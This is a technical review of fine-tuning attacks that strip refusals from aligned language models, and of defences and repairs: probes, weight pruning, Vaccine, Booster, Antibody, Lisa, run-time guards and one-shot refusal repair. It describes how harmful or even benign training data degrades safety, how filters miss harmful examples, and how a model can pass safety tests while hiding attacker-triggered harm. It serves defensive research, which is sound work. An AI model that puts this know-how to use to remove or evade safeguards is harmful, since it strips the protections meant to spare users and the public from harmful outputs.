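The most thorough direct measurement of fine-tuned models' activations comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight aligned chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They then applied the probes, without retraining them, to 138 versions of these models that they had fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests answered had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

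They read the activations at the last token of the request, when the model has processed the whole request, and at the last token of the prompt template, just before it chooses the first token of its answer. At each place, they measured separation as the gap between the probe's average scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. The table shows the median share of the aligned model's separation that remained.

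| Where the probe reads | Refusals weakened | Refusals largely intact |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 103% | 101% |
| Last token of the template | 38% | 87% |

Even in a version of Ministral-8B that answered 91.7% of harmful requests, the internal representations at the end of the request still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. At the end of the chat template, the representations of harmful requests had drifted towards those of harmless ones. This drift was larger in models that answered more harmful requests, and within one model it was larger for the requests it answered than for those it refused.

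The drift appears where the model computes the first token of its answer, which fits the evidence for shallow alignment. Cao and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their results do not prove that the drift causes compliance. Their harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, which made them easier for the probes to tell apart. With requests from other sources, the models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% at the end of the template.

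Harmful fine-tuning also seems to preserve the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned three models on harmful examples until they complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in one test. New probes trained for each attacked model still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 97% of the time. The information was therefore still present, though perhaps not in its original form. Cao and colleagues cite two earlier studies that kept the original probes. One found the signal at the end of the request nearly unchanged. The other found that a probe at the end of the template still ranked requests well, but its old threshold no longer worked.

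Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) instead suggest in *Q-realign* that safety declines because the model's activations for benign and malicious requests become less separate. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on data that was 5% malicious raised its harmful score to 40.38%, compared with 3.07% after clean data, while accuracy on general-knowledge questions barely changed (48.0% and 48.4%). Separation between the two groups of requests fell at most layers. They measured it by averaging activations over all tokens and comparing the distance between the groups with the spread within each group. That ratio can shrink while a probe can still separate the groups cleanly, so their result does not show that the model has lost the distinction.

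Recognising harm and refusing it may involve separate signals even in aligned models. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B diverge most in its late layers. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the template tokens that normally come before a reply and inserted them partway through harmful answers. The activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer grew longer, so the signal of harm persists well past the point where refusals usually occur.

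### Watching a refusal form

Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Gemma 2 9B. This technique converts the activation at each layer into its most likely tokens, as if that layer were the last. For one harmful prompt, the lens gave words such as "apologize" and "sorry" in the aligned model from layer 27 to the final layer, 42.

| Training method used in the attack | Tokens in the later layers |
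|---|---|
| LoRA | Refusal words, much as before the attack |
| DPO | Weaker signs of refusal, such as "not" and "sure" |
| ORPO | Words for the harmful act itself, from layer 30 onwards |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to what each method rewards. DPO's preference term lowers the probability of refusing without specifying what to write instead. ORPO also trains the model to produce the harmful answer word by word. LoRA fine-tuning does this too, but has no term that penalises refusals.

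The surviving refusal words in the LoRA row come from an attack that failed to break Gemma 2's refusals, so they don't mean that LoRA attacks usually leave refusals in place. Tan and colleagues made a similar measurement over many malicious requests on Llama 2, where a LoRA attack did work. The aligned model refused nearly all of the requests when they decoded its answers from layer 20 or later. With more malicious data in the fine-tuning set, fewer than 20% of the answers were refusals even at layer 30.

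Zhang and colleagues conclude that ORPO completely overwrites the safety mechanism, but one prompt is weak evidence for that. The logit lens shows which words the model is close to producing, so it could miss a signal of harm that no longer affects the output. Probes find this kind of signal in other attacked models.

### Do refusals have their own weights?

If refusals depended on a few weights that the task did not need, fine-tuning could destroy one and spare the other. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for such weights in Llama 2's chat models. They scored each weight $W_{ij}$ by

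$$I_{ij} = \left| W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|,$$

which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They averaged the score over a set of refusals and then over a set of ordinary instructions, and picked out the weights that mattered for the former but not for the latter.

Setting fewer than 3% of the 7-billion-weight model's weights to zero raised the success rate of attacks on it from 0% to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally, but only when the weights needed to follow ordinary instructions were left in place. Removing the weights with the highest safety scores regardless of their other uses lowered accuracy to about 35%. Some of the weights that matter most for refusals therefore also support the model's general abilities.

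Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 50 ordinary Alpaca examples, which raised the attack success rate to 91%, counting any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Freezing the 48% of weights most important for safety made no difference, and freezing 67% lowered the rate only to 85%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. If so, the weights that produce refusals in the aligned model may not be the ones that an attack changes.

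Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, doubt that refusals have a region of their own at all. They studied five pairs of base and aligned models from the Llama and Qwen families, none larger than 7 billion weights. Subtracting the base weights from the aligned ones gave the change that alignment had made, and they extracted the main directions of that change. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, which produced a further change $\Delta$, and removed the part of it that lay along the alignment directions:

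$$\tilde{\Delta} = (I - P_k)\,\Delta,$$

where $P_k$ projects onto the $k$ largest alignment directions. If the harm were concentrated there, removing that part should have made the models safer without hurting their mathematics. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Removing alignment directions even cost more accuracy than removing random ones, with about the same gain in safety. The changes from harmful training also overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with those from alignment.

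These results count against a simple picture in which safety and skill occupy separate parts of the model, but they don't rule out the small set of weights that Wei and colleagues found. Alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions, so alignment's largest directions probably contain much more than refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues tried to isolate safety by training base models only on BeaverTails answers marked as safe, but Guan and colleagues noted that many of those answers are neutral replies. The damage that Ponkshe and colleagues were trying to remove was also mild. Mixed training raised the harm score of Qwen2.5-7B from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5.

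The activations for harmful and useful prompts overlapped in a similar way, varying along many of the same directions. The probes can still work, because two groups can spread out in the same directions and have different averages.

### What the explanations predict about repair

If only the training loss mattered, repair would not have to reduce the model's task skill. Refusing harmful requests and writing SQL are compatible, so any drop in skill would be the fault of the repair method.

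If alignment is shallow, repair should be quick. An attack that changes the opening of an answer in six updates should be reversible with similarly little training on refusals. But a repair that restores only the opening would be as easy to break as the original safety training. After the kind of damage Tian and colleagues found, the repaired model might also begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer, so a test would have to check the whole reply.

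The activation evidence is encouraging for a defender with little data. If the attacked model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones, it does not have to relearn which requests to refuse, and a modest set of examples might restore refusals on subjects the examples do not cover. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the surviving signal can restore refusals, and they list this as an open question. The drift they measured was at the end of the template, so a repair made under one template might not fully carry over to another.

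The two studies of weights lead to conflicting predictions. If a small set of weights supports refusals and little else, copying those weights back from the aligned model should restore safety with almost no loss of task skill, unless the attack changed other weights in a way that bypasses them. If safety and skill share the same directions throughout the model, every gain in refusals should reduce the skill somewhat.

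## What can a provider do without repairing the weights?

A provider that does the fine-tuning itself can try to prevent the damage by filtering the uploaded data, hardening the model in advance, or restricting what the training changes. It can also try to contain the damage by putting a guard in front of the finished model. All of these methods have lowered attack success rates in experiments, but filters miss harmful examples, many training defences weaken when the training is faster or longer, and a guard works only for someone who controls how the model runs.

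### Filtering the uploaded data

Yang and colleagues tested five filters on the 1,500 harmful questions they used in their attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4o removed the most, 1,108 (74%), followed by WildGuard with 1,075, Llama Guard 2 with 860, ShieldGemma with 771, and OpenAI's Moderation API with 602. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with only the 392 pairs that GPT-4o missed. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, averaged over their five tasks.

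| Model | No harmful pairs | 100 random pairs | 392 pairs the filter missed | All 1,500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 4.1 | 35.5 | 36.2 | 62.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 11.9 | 55.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.3 | 1.6 | 18.2 | 58.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.2 | 40.5 | 48.7 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 3.7 | 39.9 | 39.1 | 52.6 |

Filtering made every model safer, but it helped Llama 2 7B far more than Mistral. The 392 harmful pairs that the filter missed did about as much damage to Gemma and Qwen as 100 random ones, so they were probably milder than average. A filter that catches the worst examples is more useful than its hit rate implies, but filtering doesn't help much if 100 ordinary harmful pairs are enough to make a model unsafe.

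The experiment counted only misses, but a filter can also reject clean data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers complain that the service rejected training files they describe as clean. Outsiders can't check those complaints, but a stricter filter would presumably lead to more. Even a strict filter would probably miss Guan and colleagues' harmless outliers. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed on OpenAI's own service, in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, that attackers can also make harmful training data hard for a filter to recognise.

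### What commercial services check

Because filters miss some harmful data, the large services also test the finished model. Microsoft's documentation from March 2025 describes both steps. The service scans the training data, and if it finds harmful content above a set severity, it stops the job and reports the type of harm. Otherwise, the job goes ahead, and the service tests the trained model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

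OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes a similar test in 13 categories, including hate, violence, illicit advice and instructions for self-harm. If a model falls below the pass threshold in any category, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which categories it failed. The test doesn't repair the model, so the customer has to change the data and train again. It would probably catch a crude mixed attack like the one on the SQL model, which answered more than half of all harmful questions. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a model can pass such a test and still behave harmfully under conditions that only the attacker knows.

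By December 2026, OpenAI was closing its fine-tuning service. New users can no longer join, according to OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide. Active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a company notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft planned to offer GPT-4o fine-tuning for longer than OpenAI, with training ending no earlier than late September 2026 and tuned models running until March 31, 2027. Checking the answers of existing fine-tuned models will soon matter more than checking new uploads.

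### Hardening the model before fine-tuning

A provider can also harden the model once, during safety training, so that harmful examples do less damage if they get through. Every customer then starts from the hardened model.

Vaccine, from 2024, was one of the first methods of this kind. To prepare the model for the shifts in its activations that later fine-tuning may cause, Vaccine shifts them on purpose during safety training. If $h_l$ is the output of the attention module in layer $l$ (the part that combines information from different tokens), and $g_l$ is the gradient of the safety loss with respect to $h_l$, the model trains on

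$$\tilde{h}_l = h_l + \rho\,\frac{g_l}{\lVert g_l \rVert}.$$

The gradient points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so this is roughly the worst shift of size $\rho$. A model that learns to refuse despite this shift should still refuse after fine-tuning shifts its activations by a similar amount. A larger $\rho$ protects against larger shifts but makes the safety training harder.

RepNoise, which Rosati and colleagues also published in 2024, tries to remove the harmful knowledge that a fine-tuning attack would bring back. It trains the model on harmful text until the activations for that text resemble random noise. An attacker should then have to teach the model most of that knowledge again.

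A third method, Booster, works on the weights. At each step of safety training it computes the gradient $g_h$ on a batch of harmful examples, takes a small trial step that makes the model more harmful, and computes the gradient again at the new point, giving $\tilde{g}_h$. It then undoes the trial step and updates the model with

$$g = g_{\text{safe}} + \lambda\,(g_h - \tilde{g}_h),$$

where $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the ordinary gradient on refusals. The difference in brackets is large where one harmful step makes fast progress. Adding it moves the model towards weights from which harmful training gets off to a slow start.

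Vaccine and Booster protect different things, so Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined them into VaccineBooster. They gave Llama-2-7B three versions of safety training, producing three models that refused every test prompt. They then fine-tuned each model on 500 harmful examples.

| Safety training | Refusals after the attack | Moderation score (lower is safer) |
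|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster | 50% | 0.401 |
| VaccineBooster | 20% | 0.315 |

The combination produced the mildest content and the fewest refusals. Akram and colleagues suggest that shifting the activations mainly affects what the model writes, while Booster's term helps to preserve refusals. Their evidence is too limited to settle this, because they used ten prompts and one run per method, and when they repeated the VaccineBooster run with the same settings, it kept 40% of its refusals instead of 20%. They also had no undefended model for comparison, and without task data they couldn't test whether the defence would preserve a customer's skill. The most reliable result may be that every version lost at least half of its refusals after one pass through the harmful data.

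Antibody, another method from 2026, has stronger evidence behind it. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, start from an idea close to Booster's. They measure how far the loss on harmful examples could fall if the weights moved a short distance $\rho$:

$$S(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\lVert \phi - \theta \rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi).$$

Safety training then lowers $S$ together with the ordinary loss on refusals. Where $S$ is near zero, the harmful loss is nearly flat, so harmful examples produce small gradients and early updates barely move the model towards compliance. The loss on refusals keeps the harmful loss high, so the model sits on a plateau rather than at a minimum. Antibody adjusts the strength of the flattening at every step. With a fixed strength, its update would be the same as Booster's.

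Nguyen and colleagues tested the flattening separately. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 80% of them mathematics problems and 20% harmful pairs. Flattening lowered the share of harmful answers from 23.9% to 13.0%, a reduction of a little under half, and mathematics accuracy rose from 10.9% to 16.0%. To remove most of the remaining harmful answers, they also had to change the fine-tuning.

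### Restricting what fine-tuning changes

Lisa (2024) alternates between two kinds of training. For some steps the model trains on the customer's data, and for the next few it trains on the provider's own examples of refusals. An extra penalty keeps each phase from moving far from where the previous one ended:

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{prev}} \rVert^2.$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the data the model is currently training on, and $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ is the set of weights at the last switch. Without the penalty, a long phase on the customer's data could undo the refusals before the next safety phase began. LDIFS, an earlier method, uses no safety data and penalises differences between the model's activations and those of the aligned model.

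The constrained loss that Qi and colleagues used to test shallow alignment, often called soft-SFT, restricts individual tokens. As An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, write it, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log \sigma(\beta_t r_t), \qquad r_t = \log\frac{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

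where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The number $r_t$ measures how much more likely the model now finds token $y_t$ than the aligned model did. Each token's gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by $2\sigma(-\beta_t r_t)$. At the start of training $r_t = 0$ and the multiplier is 1, so the model learns as usual. As the token becomes more likely, the multiplier shrinks, and $\beta_t$ controls how quickly. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1. With $\beta_t = 2$ the multiplier has dropped to 0.02 and learning has almost stopped, but with $\beta_t = 0.1$ it is still 0.89.

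Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ high only for the first few tokens. The loss applies to harmful and useful answers alike, so it also constrains the opening tokens of task answers, which may be why their mathematics score fell. An and colleagues object that someone has to choose $\beta_t$ by hand, and that the choice depends on knowing where in an answer the harm is decided. Yang and colleagues found that soft-SFT preserved task scores but left some models, notably Mistral, answering harmful questions.

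An and colleagues' own method, Dual-Reference SFT, sets the restriction automatically by comparing the aligned model with a copy deliberately made harmful. Training proceeds normally on tokens that both models give about the same probability, but nearly stops on tokens that the harmful copy gives a far higher probability. If the harmful copy's probability is nine times the aligned model's, for example, the gradient shrinks to about a fifth. They report that the method preserves refusals in ordinary mixed attacks. It requires the provider to keep two extra models available during every training job.

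Antibody restricts whole examples. For each example in a batch, it compares the probability of the target answer $y_i$ with that of a stock refusal $y_r$, and turns the result into a weight:

$$r_i = \log\frac{P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{P_\theta(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}.$$

A model that still refuses harmful requests gives a harmful example a low $r_i$, so the example has little influence on the update. An example whose $r_i$ is higher by $2\tau$ counts about seven times as much. The model is in effect filtering its own training data, which works only while it is more likely to refuse than comply. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a step to the safety training: they shift the weights slightly in a harmful direction and train the model to refuse from that point. In the mathematics experiment, the weighting lowered harmful answers from 13.0% to 4.4%,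 and the extra step lowered them to 1.2%. The model still solved 15.1% of the problems, more than the undefended model.

They also compared Antibody with earlier defences on four tasks, each with 20% harmful data. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, and its last column gives the task score averaged over all four tasks.

| Defence (Llama-2-7B) | Film reviews | News topics | Mathematics | General instructions | Average task score |
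|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 | 39.5 | 62.6 |
| Vaccine | 44.2 | 39.7 | 23.6 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| Lisa | 22.9 | 20.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 61.0 |
| Booster | 14.3 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 36.9 | 65.2 |
| Antibody | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 24.2 | 63.5 |

Vaccine did worse than no defence on three of the four tasks. Antibody did best on the three narrow tasks but let through almost a quarter of harmful requests after training on general instructions. Lisa was safer there, with nearly the same task score. General instructions resemble harmful requests more closely than film reviews do, which may make the weights less reliable. On mathematics data, the share of harmful requests that Antibody let through stayed between 0.9% and 1.3% as the harmful fraction of the data rose from 0 to 0.25, while the undefended model's share rose from 2.1% to 27.9%.

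### Larger learning rates and longer training

Each of these defences was tested at particular training settings, and Huang and colleagues suspected that their success partly depended on those settings. Before introducing Antidote, which prunes weights after fine-tuning, they tested Vaccine, RepNoise, Lisa and LDIFS at a range of learning rates and numbers of epochs. With all four defences, models gave more harmful answers as either increased. The table shows their results for film reviews after 20 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$.

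| Defence | Harmful answers, clean data | Harmful answers, 20% harmful data | Task accuracy, 20% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 79.4% | 95.2% |
| Vaccine | 44.8% | 81.5% | 95.2% |
| RepNoise | 42.4% | 77.9% | 94.4% |
| Lisa | 53.0% | 68.2% | 93.2% |
| LDIFS | 51.7% | 72.3% | 93.2% |

Vaccine and RepNoise made the model somewhat safer after clean training, but training on harmful data removed that gain. Lisa and LDIFS kept part of their effect. Because these models started with weak refusals, even a perfect defence could have improved on the undefended model by only about 27 points. Lisa improved on it by 11 points.

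Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. Hardening protects a model against only a limited amount of harmful training, so larger or more numerous updates eventually overcome it. Defences that tie the model to its aligned version fail because large updates move the weights too far for the penalty to bring them back. Both explanations fit the rough formula for the push from harmful data, which multiplies the learning rate by the number of epochs.

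A provider could keep the learning rate low, but Huang and colleagues argue that some tasks need a high rate or many epochs. A defence can also look safe because the model has learned very little. When they trained with the Lisa defence on only 1,000 film-review examples, harmful answers stayed at 52.4%, about the same as with clean training, but the model classified only 33.7% of the reviews correctly, compared with 94.7% without the defence. Guessing between the two labels would have scored about 50%, so the model presumably often failed to give a valid label.

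Later methods have partly answered the objection. Nguyen and colleagues tested Antibody and Booster at different learning rates and numbers of epochs. As the number of epochs rose from 10 to 100, the share of harmful answers grew much larger with Booster but stayed below 10% with Antibody. Antibody also remained effective at higher learning rates than Booster, but harmful answers began to rise sharply at $10^{-4}$, the rate Huang and colleagues had used for film reviews. Training at that rate may move the weights out of the flat region, which has a limited radius.

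How much this matters depends on the learning rate the task needs. In Huang and colleagues' mathematics experiment, raising the rate above $10^{-5}$ barely improved accuracy, and Antibody works well at that rate. A provider that sets the learning rate could stay in that range for many jobs, but an attacker with a private copy of the model can choose a higher one.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, restrict the direction of the updates as well as their size. They subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of the aligned one, which gives an alignment direction, and penalise every part of an update that points elsewhere:

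$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert C_\perp \Delta W \rVert^2,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights and $C_\perp$ removes the part of it along the alignment direction. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to sort news stories for ten epochs at $5 \times 10^{-5}$, with 20% harmful data. The model gave harmful answers to 6.0% of requests, compared with 20.0% for Lisa and 46.8% with no defence. Task accuracy was 82.8%, 76.6% and 83.8% respectively.

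*AsFT* explains its results by proposing that updates along the alignment direction are safe and updates at right angles to it are dangerous. The measurements behind this explanation are less convincing than the results. Harmful updates were almost exactly at right angles to the alignment direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.0006), but random updates were nearly at right angles too (0.0085), as most changes are to any chosen direction in a model with billions of weights. The penalty may therefore work mostly by keeping the weights close to where they started. If so, a high enough learning rate should weaken it, as it weakened Lisa and LDIFS.

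### Guards at run time

The remaining option is to leave the attacked model as it is and intervene when someone uses it. Yang and colleagues tried this with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations as it runs. They computed the harmful direction in the aligned model and in the attacked one, and used the difference,

$$V = d_{\text{harm}}(M_0) - d_{\text{harm}}(M_a),$$

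to push the attacked model's activations back towards where they had been. The starting scores match those of Llama 2 7B after training to detect AI-polished abstracts with 1,500 harmful pairs mixed in.

| Steering | Harmful questions answered | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 94.3 |
| Add $V$ | 20.1% | 86.6 |
| Add only the part of $V$ perpendicular to the benign direction | 22.7% | 86.3 |
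| Add twice that part | 3.4% | 74.3 |

Steering reduced the harm considerably, but it also greatly reduced the model's skill at classifying abstracts. The perpendicular version leaves out the part of the steering vector that lies along the average activation for harmless prompts, so in principle it should have spared those prompts, but it reduced skill just as much. A likely reason is that steering changes the activations for every prompt, including the abstracts.

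A guard that intervenes only on harmful prompts avoids this drawback. Services often classify prompts with a separate model such as Llama Guard, which is the same for every model it protects. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a small guard for each fine-tuned model. The guard is a side network, 3–4% of the size of the main model, that reads the main model's activations and gives each prompt a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful). Prompts scoring above 0.5 get a refusal. The rest go to the fine-tuned model, which answers as it would without the guard.

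Training a new side network for every customer would be slow, so HyperSafe generates each one's weights with a second network, a hypernetwork. Aliev and colleagues first fine-tuned the same original model on many different datasets and trained a side network for each fine-tuned version, using task prompts and harmful prompts from BeaverTails. They then trained the hypernetwork to predict a side network's weights from the fine-tuned model's average activations. For a new model, the provider runs 50 ordinary prompts from the model's task and averages the activations at each layer. The hypernetwork then generates the side network in one pass, with no further training and no safety data.

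They tested this on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B with 12 datasets, split into three groups of four, leaving each group out of the hypernetwork's training in turn. Without the guard, fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful answers to between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and the safety test. With the guard, every fine-tuned model was below 1% on all three tests. That is safer than the original aligned models, which answered up to 4.7% of harmful prompts. Average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% for Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen. Accuracy fell more on a few tasks, such as sorting news stories, where Llama dropped from 94.1% to 90.6%, probably because the guard refused some harmless stories.

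Aliev and colleagues also report that HyperSafe beats Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion weights. On two sets of harmful prompts that neither guard had trained on, Llama Guard missed 6.5% and 6.7%, and HyperSafe missed almost none. On BeaverTails they report 53.6% for Llama Guard and 0.1% for HyperSafe, but the larger figure can't be a rate of harmful answers, because the fine-tuned Llama models gave harmful answers only 22.4% of the time on average with no guard. The figure probably counts prompts that Llama Guard let through, many of which the model would have refused anyway, so the comparison exaggerates HyperSafe's advantage on that test.

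The main HyperSafe experiments used models damaged by ordinary task data, not by a mixed attack. There is some reason to expect the guard to work after a mixed attack too, since attacked models still represent harmful and harmless requests differently, and the side network reads those representations. But a mixed attack could change the activations in ways the hypernetwork never saw in training. Removing instruction-following datasets from the hypernetwork's training made the guards noticeably worse on new models, so its coverage depends on the variety of models it learned from.

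Run-time guards offer no protection against a user who holds the weights. HyperSafe leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged, which preserves the task skill but also lets anyone with the model file run it without the side network. A steering vector or a separate classifier can be skipped in the same way, because each is an extra step in the software around the model. A provider can enforce that step on its own servers, and so can a company that hosts someone else's model for the public. A repair to the weights would be part of the file itself, although whoever holds the file could fine-tune the refusals away again.

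## Can further safety training restore refusals?

In most published tests, further safety training restores much of a model's refusal behaviour, sometimes with very little data. The defender trains the attacked model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model starts refusing other harmful requests. In one study, training on a single refusal made three models at least as safe as they had been before a mixed attack, with almost no loss of task skill. In another, two models still answered about 30% of harmful requests after training on 6,500 examples. The results depend on the training objective, the choice of refusals, and probably how the researchers measured success.

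### Supervised training, DPO and ORPO

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on refusals, using the same next-token loss $\ell$ as the attack. For a harmful request $x$ and a safe answer $y^+$, the supervised loss is $L_{\text{SFT}} = \ell(\theta; x, y^+)$. This teaches the model to reproduce the safe answer token by token. The harmful answer $y^-$ does not appear in the loss, but making the model more likely to start with "I cannot" makes other openings less likely.

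Preference methods train on both answers. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy called the reference, and rewards it for favouring $y^+$ over $y^-$ more strongly than the reference does:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the soft-SFT loss, and $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the reference. The model starts out identical to the reference, which gives a loss of 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.58 if the harmful answer becomes ten times less likely and the safe answer's probability stays the same. DPO can therefore lower the loss by suppressing harmful answers, without teaching the model any particular refusal.

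ORPO doesn't need a reference. It adds a preference term to the supervised loss:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y^- \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)},$$

where $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Suppose an attacked model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.8 and the refusal 0.2. The preference term is then $2.8\lambda$. If the repair swaps the two probabilities, the term falls to $0.06\lambda$. The supervised part of the loss meanwhile trains the model to write the refusal itself.

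### Which method repairs best

Zhang, Li and colleagues, who broke Llama 3.1's refusals with 13 examples, also made the broadest comparison of repairs. They attacked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with six training methods, then tried all six as repairs on each attacked model. Four of the methods were supervised: LoRA, its variants QLoRA and AdaLoRA, and IA3, which trains only a small set of scaling factors. The other two were DPO and ORPO. The main repair dataset had 950 examples from the public safe-rlhf collection, 50 for each of 19 kinds of harm. Each example had a request and two answers, one safer than the other.

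On Llama 3.1, repairing with DPO usually restored the most safety, except against attacks that used LoRA or QLoRA. This exception matters because LoRA takes little compute, is widely used, and needed the fewest harmful examples to make a model unsafe. DPO also reduced general ability the most and took the longest to train. The other five repair methods performed about equally well against most attacks. Repair sometimes made Llama 3.1 less safe after attacks that used IA3 or DPO, which had done the least damage.

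Repair also made Gemma 2 less safe in some cases. Only the ORPO attack had broken its refusals. After a LoRA attack, for example, it gave unsafe answers to only 9% of the test questions, compared with 2% originally. Repairing these largely undamaged models with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO increased the share of unsafe answers. All three methods train the model to copy the safer answer, which in this kind of dataset only has to be less harmful than the alternative. Copying such answers could teach a model that already refuses to start answering. DPO, which doesn't train the model to copy answers, was not among the methods that did this damage. A defender should therefore measure the attack success rate before repairing a model, since one that still refuses may be better left alone.

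The repair data also mattered. A smaller public dataset, hh-rlhf, had 500 examples covering ten kinds of harm. On Llama models attacked with LoRA, QLoRA or AdaLoRA, supervised repair with this dataset lowered the share of unsafe answers by at most 20 percentage points. In one case, a LoRA repair with this data also cut Llama's average score on general tests from 77.5 to 55.8.

Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute ORPO's success in attacks and DPO's success in repairs to differences in the data. The preferred answers in an attack are specific harmful texts, which ORPO trains the model to write and DPO does not. In a repair, they are much more varied and are only safer by comparison with the rejected answers. The researchers argue that copying the preferred answers word by word teaches the model their surface wording, whereas DPO teaches a general preference for safer answers, which carries over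 better to new requests.

They didn't test this explanation directly, but one of their results fits it. ORPO repaired Llama 3.1 best when they reused the attack dataset, which a real defender wouldn't have, and swapped the two answers so that plain refusals were preferred. If the explanation is right, ORPO should do well with such uniform targets. However, those refusals also answered the same questions the attacker had used, and that alone could have caused the improvement.

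The attack datasets in this comparison contained no task data, and the researchers measured general ability rather than a skill learned in fine-tuning. The results therefore can't show whether repairing a model with DPO would preserve the SQL skills a customer had fine-tuned it to learn.

### Repair with a single refusal

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, tested repair after genuine mixed attacks and found that one refusal was enough. To choose it, they began with 256 harmful requests in 11 categories, each paired with a refusal written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. They gave each pair $(x_i, y_i)$ a weight $w_i$, equal to 1 if they selected it and 0 if not, and fixed the number selected at $m$. The selection problem has two levels:

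$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harm}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_0 \,\|\, P_{\theta(w)}\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_a \,\|\, P_{\theta(w)}\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta(w) = \arg\min_\theta \Big[-\sum_i w_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\Big], \text{ starting from the attacked model.}$$

The lower line is ordinary supervised training on the selected refusals. The upper line scores the resulting repaired model, $P_{\theta(w)}$. The first term is small when the repaired model responds to harmful requests as the aligned model $P_0$ would, and the second is small when the repaired model handles the task as the attacked model $P_a$ does. The third term is constant for a fixed $m$, so it matters only if the search allows fractional weights.

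With $m = 1$, the search selected a question about bypassing system security checks, answered with a short apology and a reminder to follow security guidelines. The repair trains the model on this pair for ten epochs, which is ten updates with a single example, at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Choosing the pair requires the aligned model and some task data, but training on it requires neither, so someone who has only the attacked model could try the published pair.

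The researchers mixed 100 harmful examples into SQL training data and then repaired the resulting models.

| Model | Attack success, original | After attack | After repair | SQL score, attacked | SQL score, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 96.7% | 0.0% | 97.3 | 97.1 |
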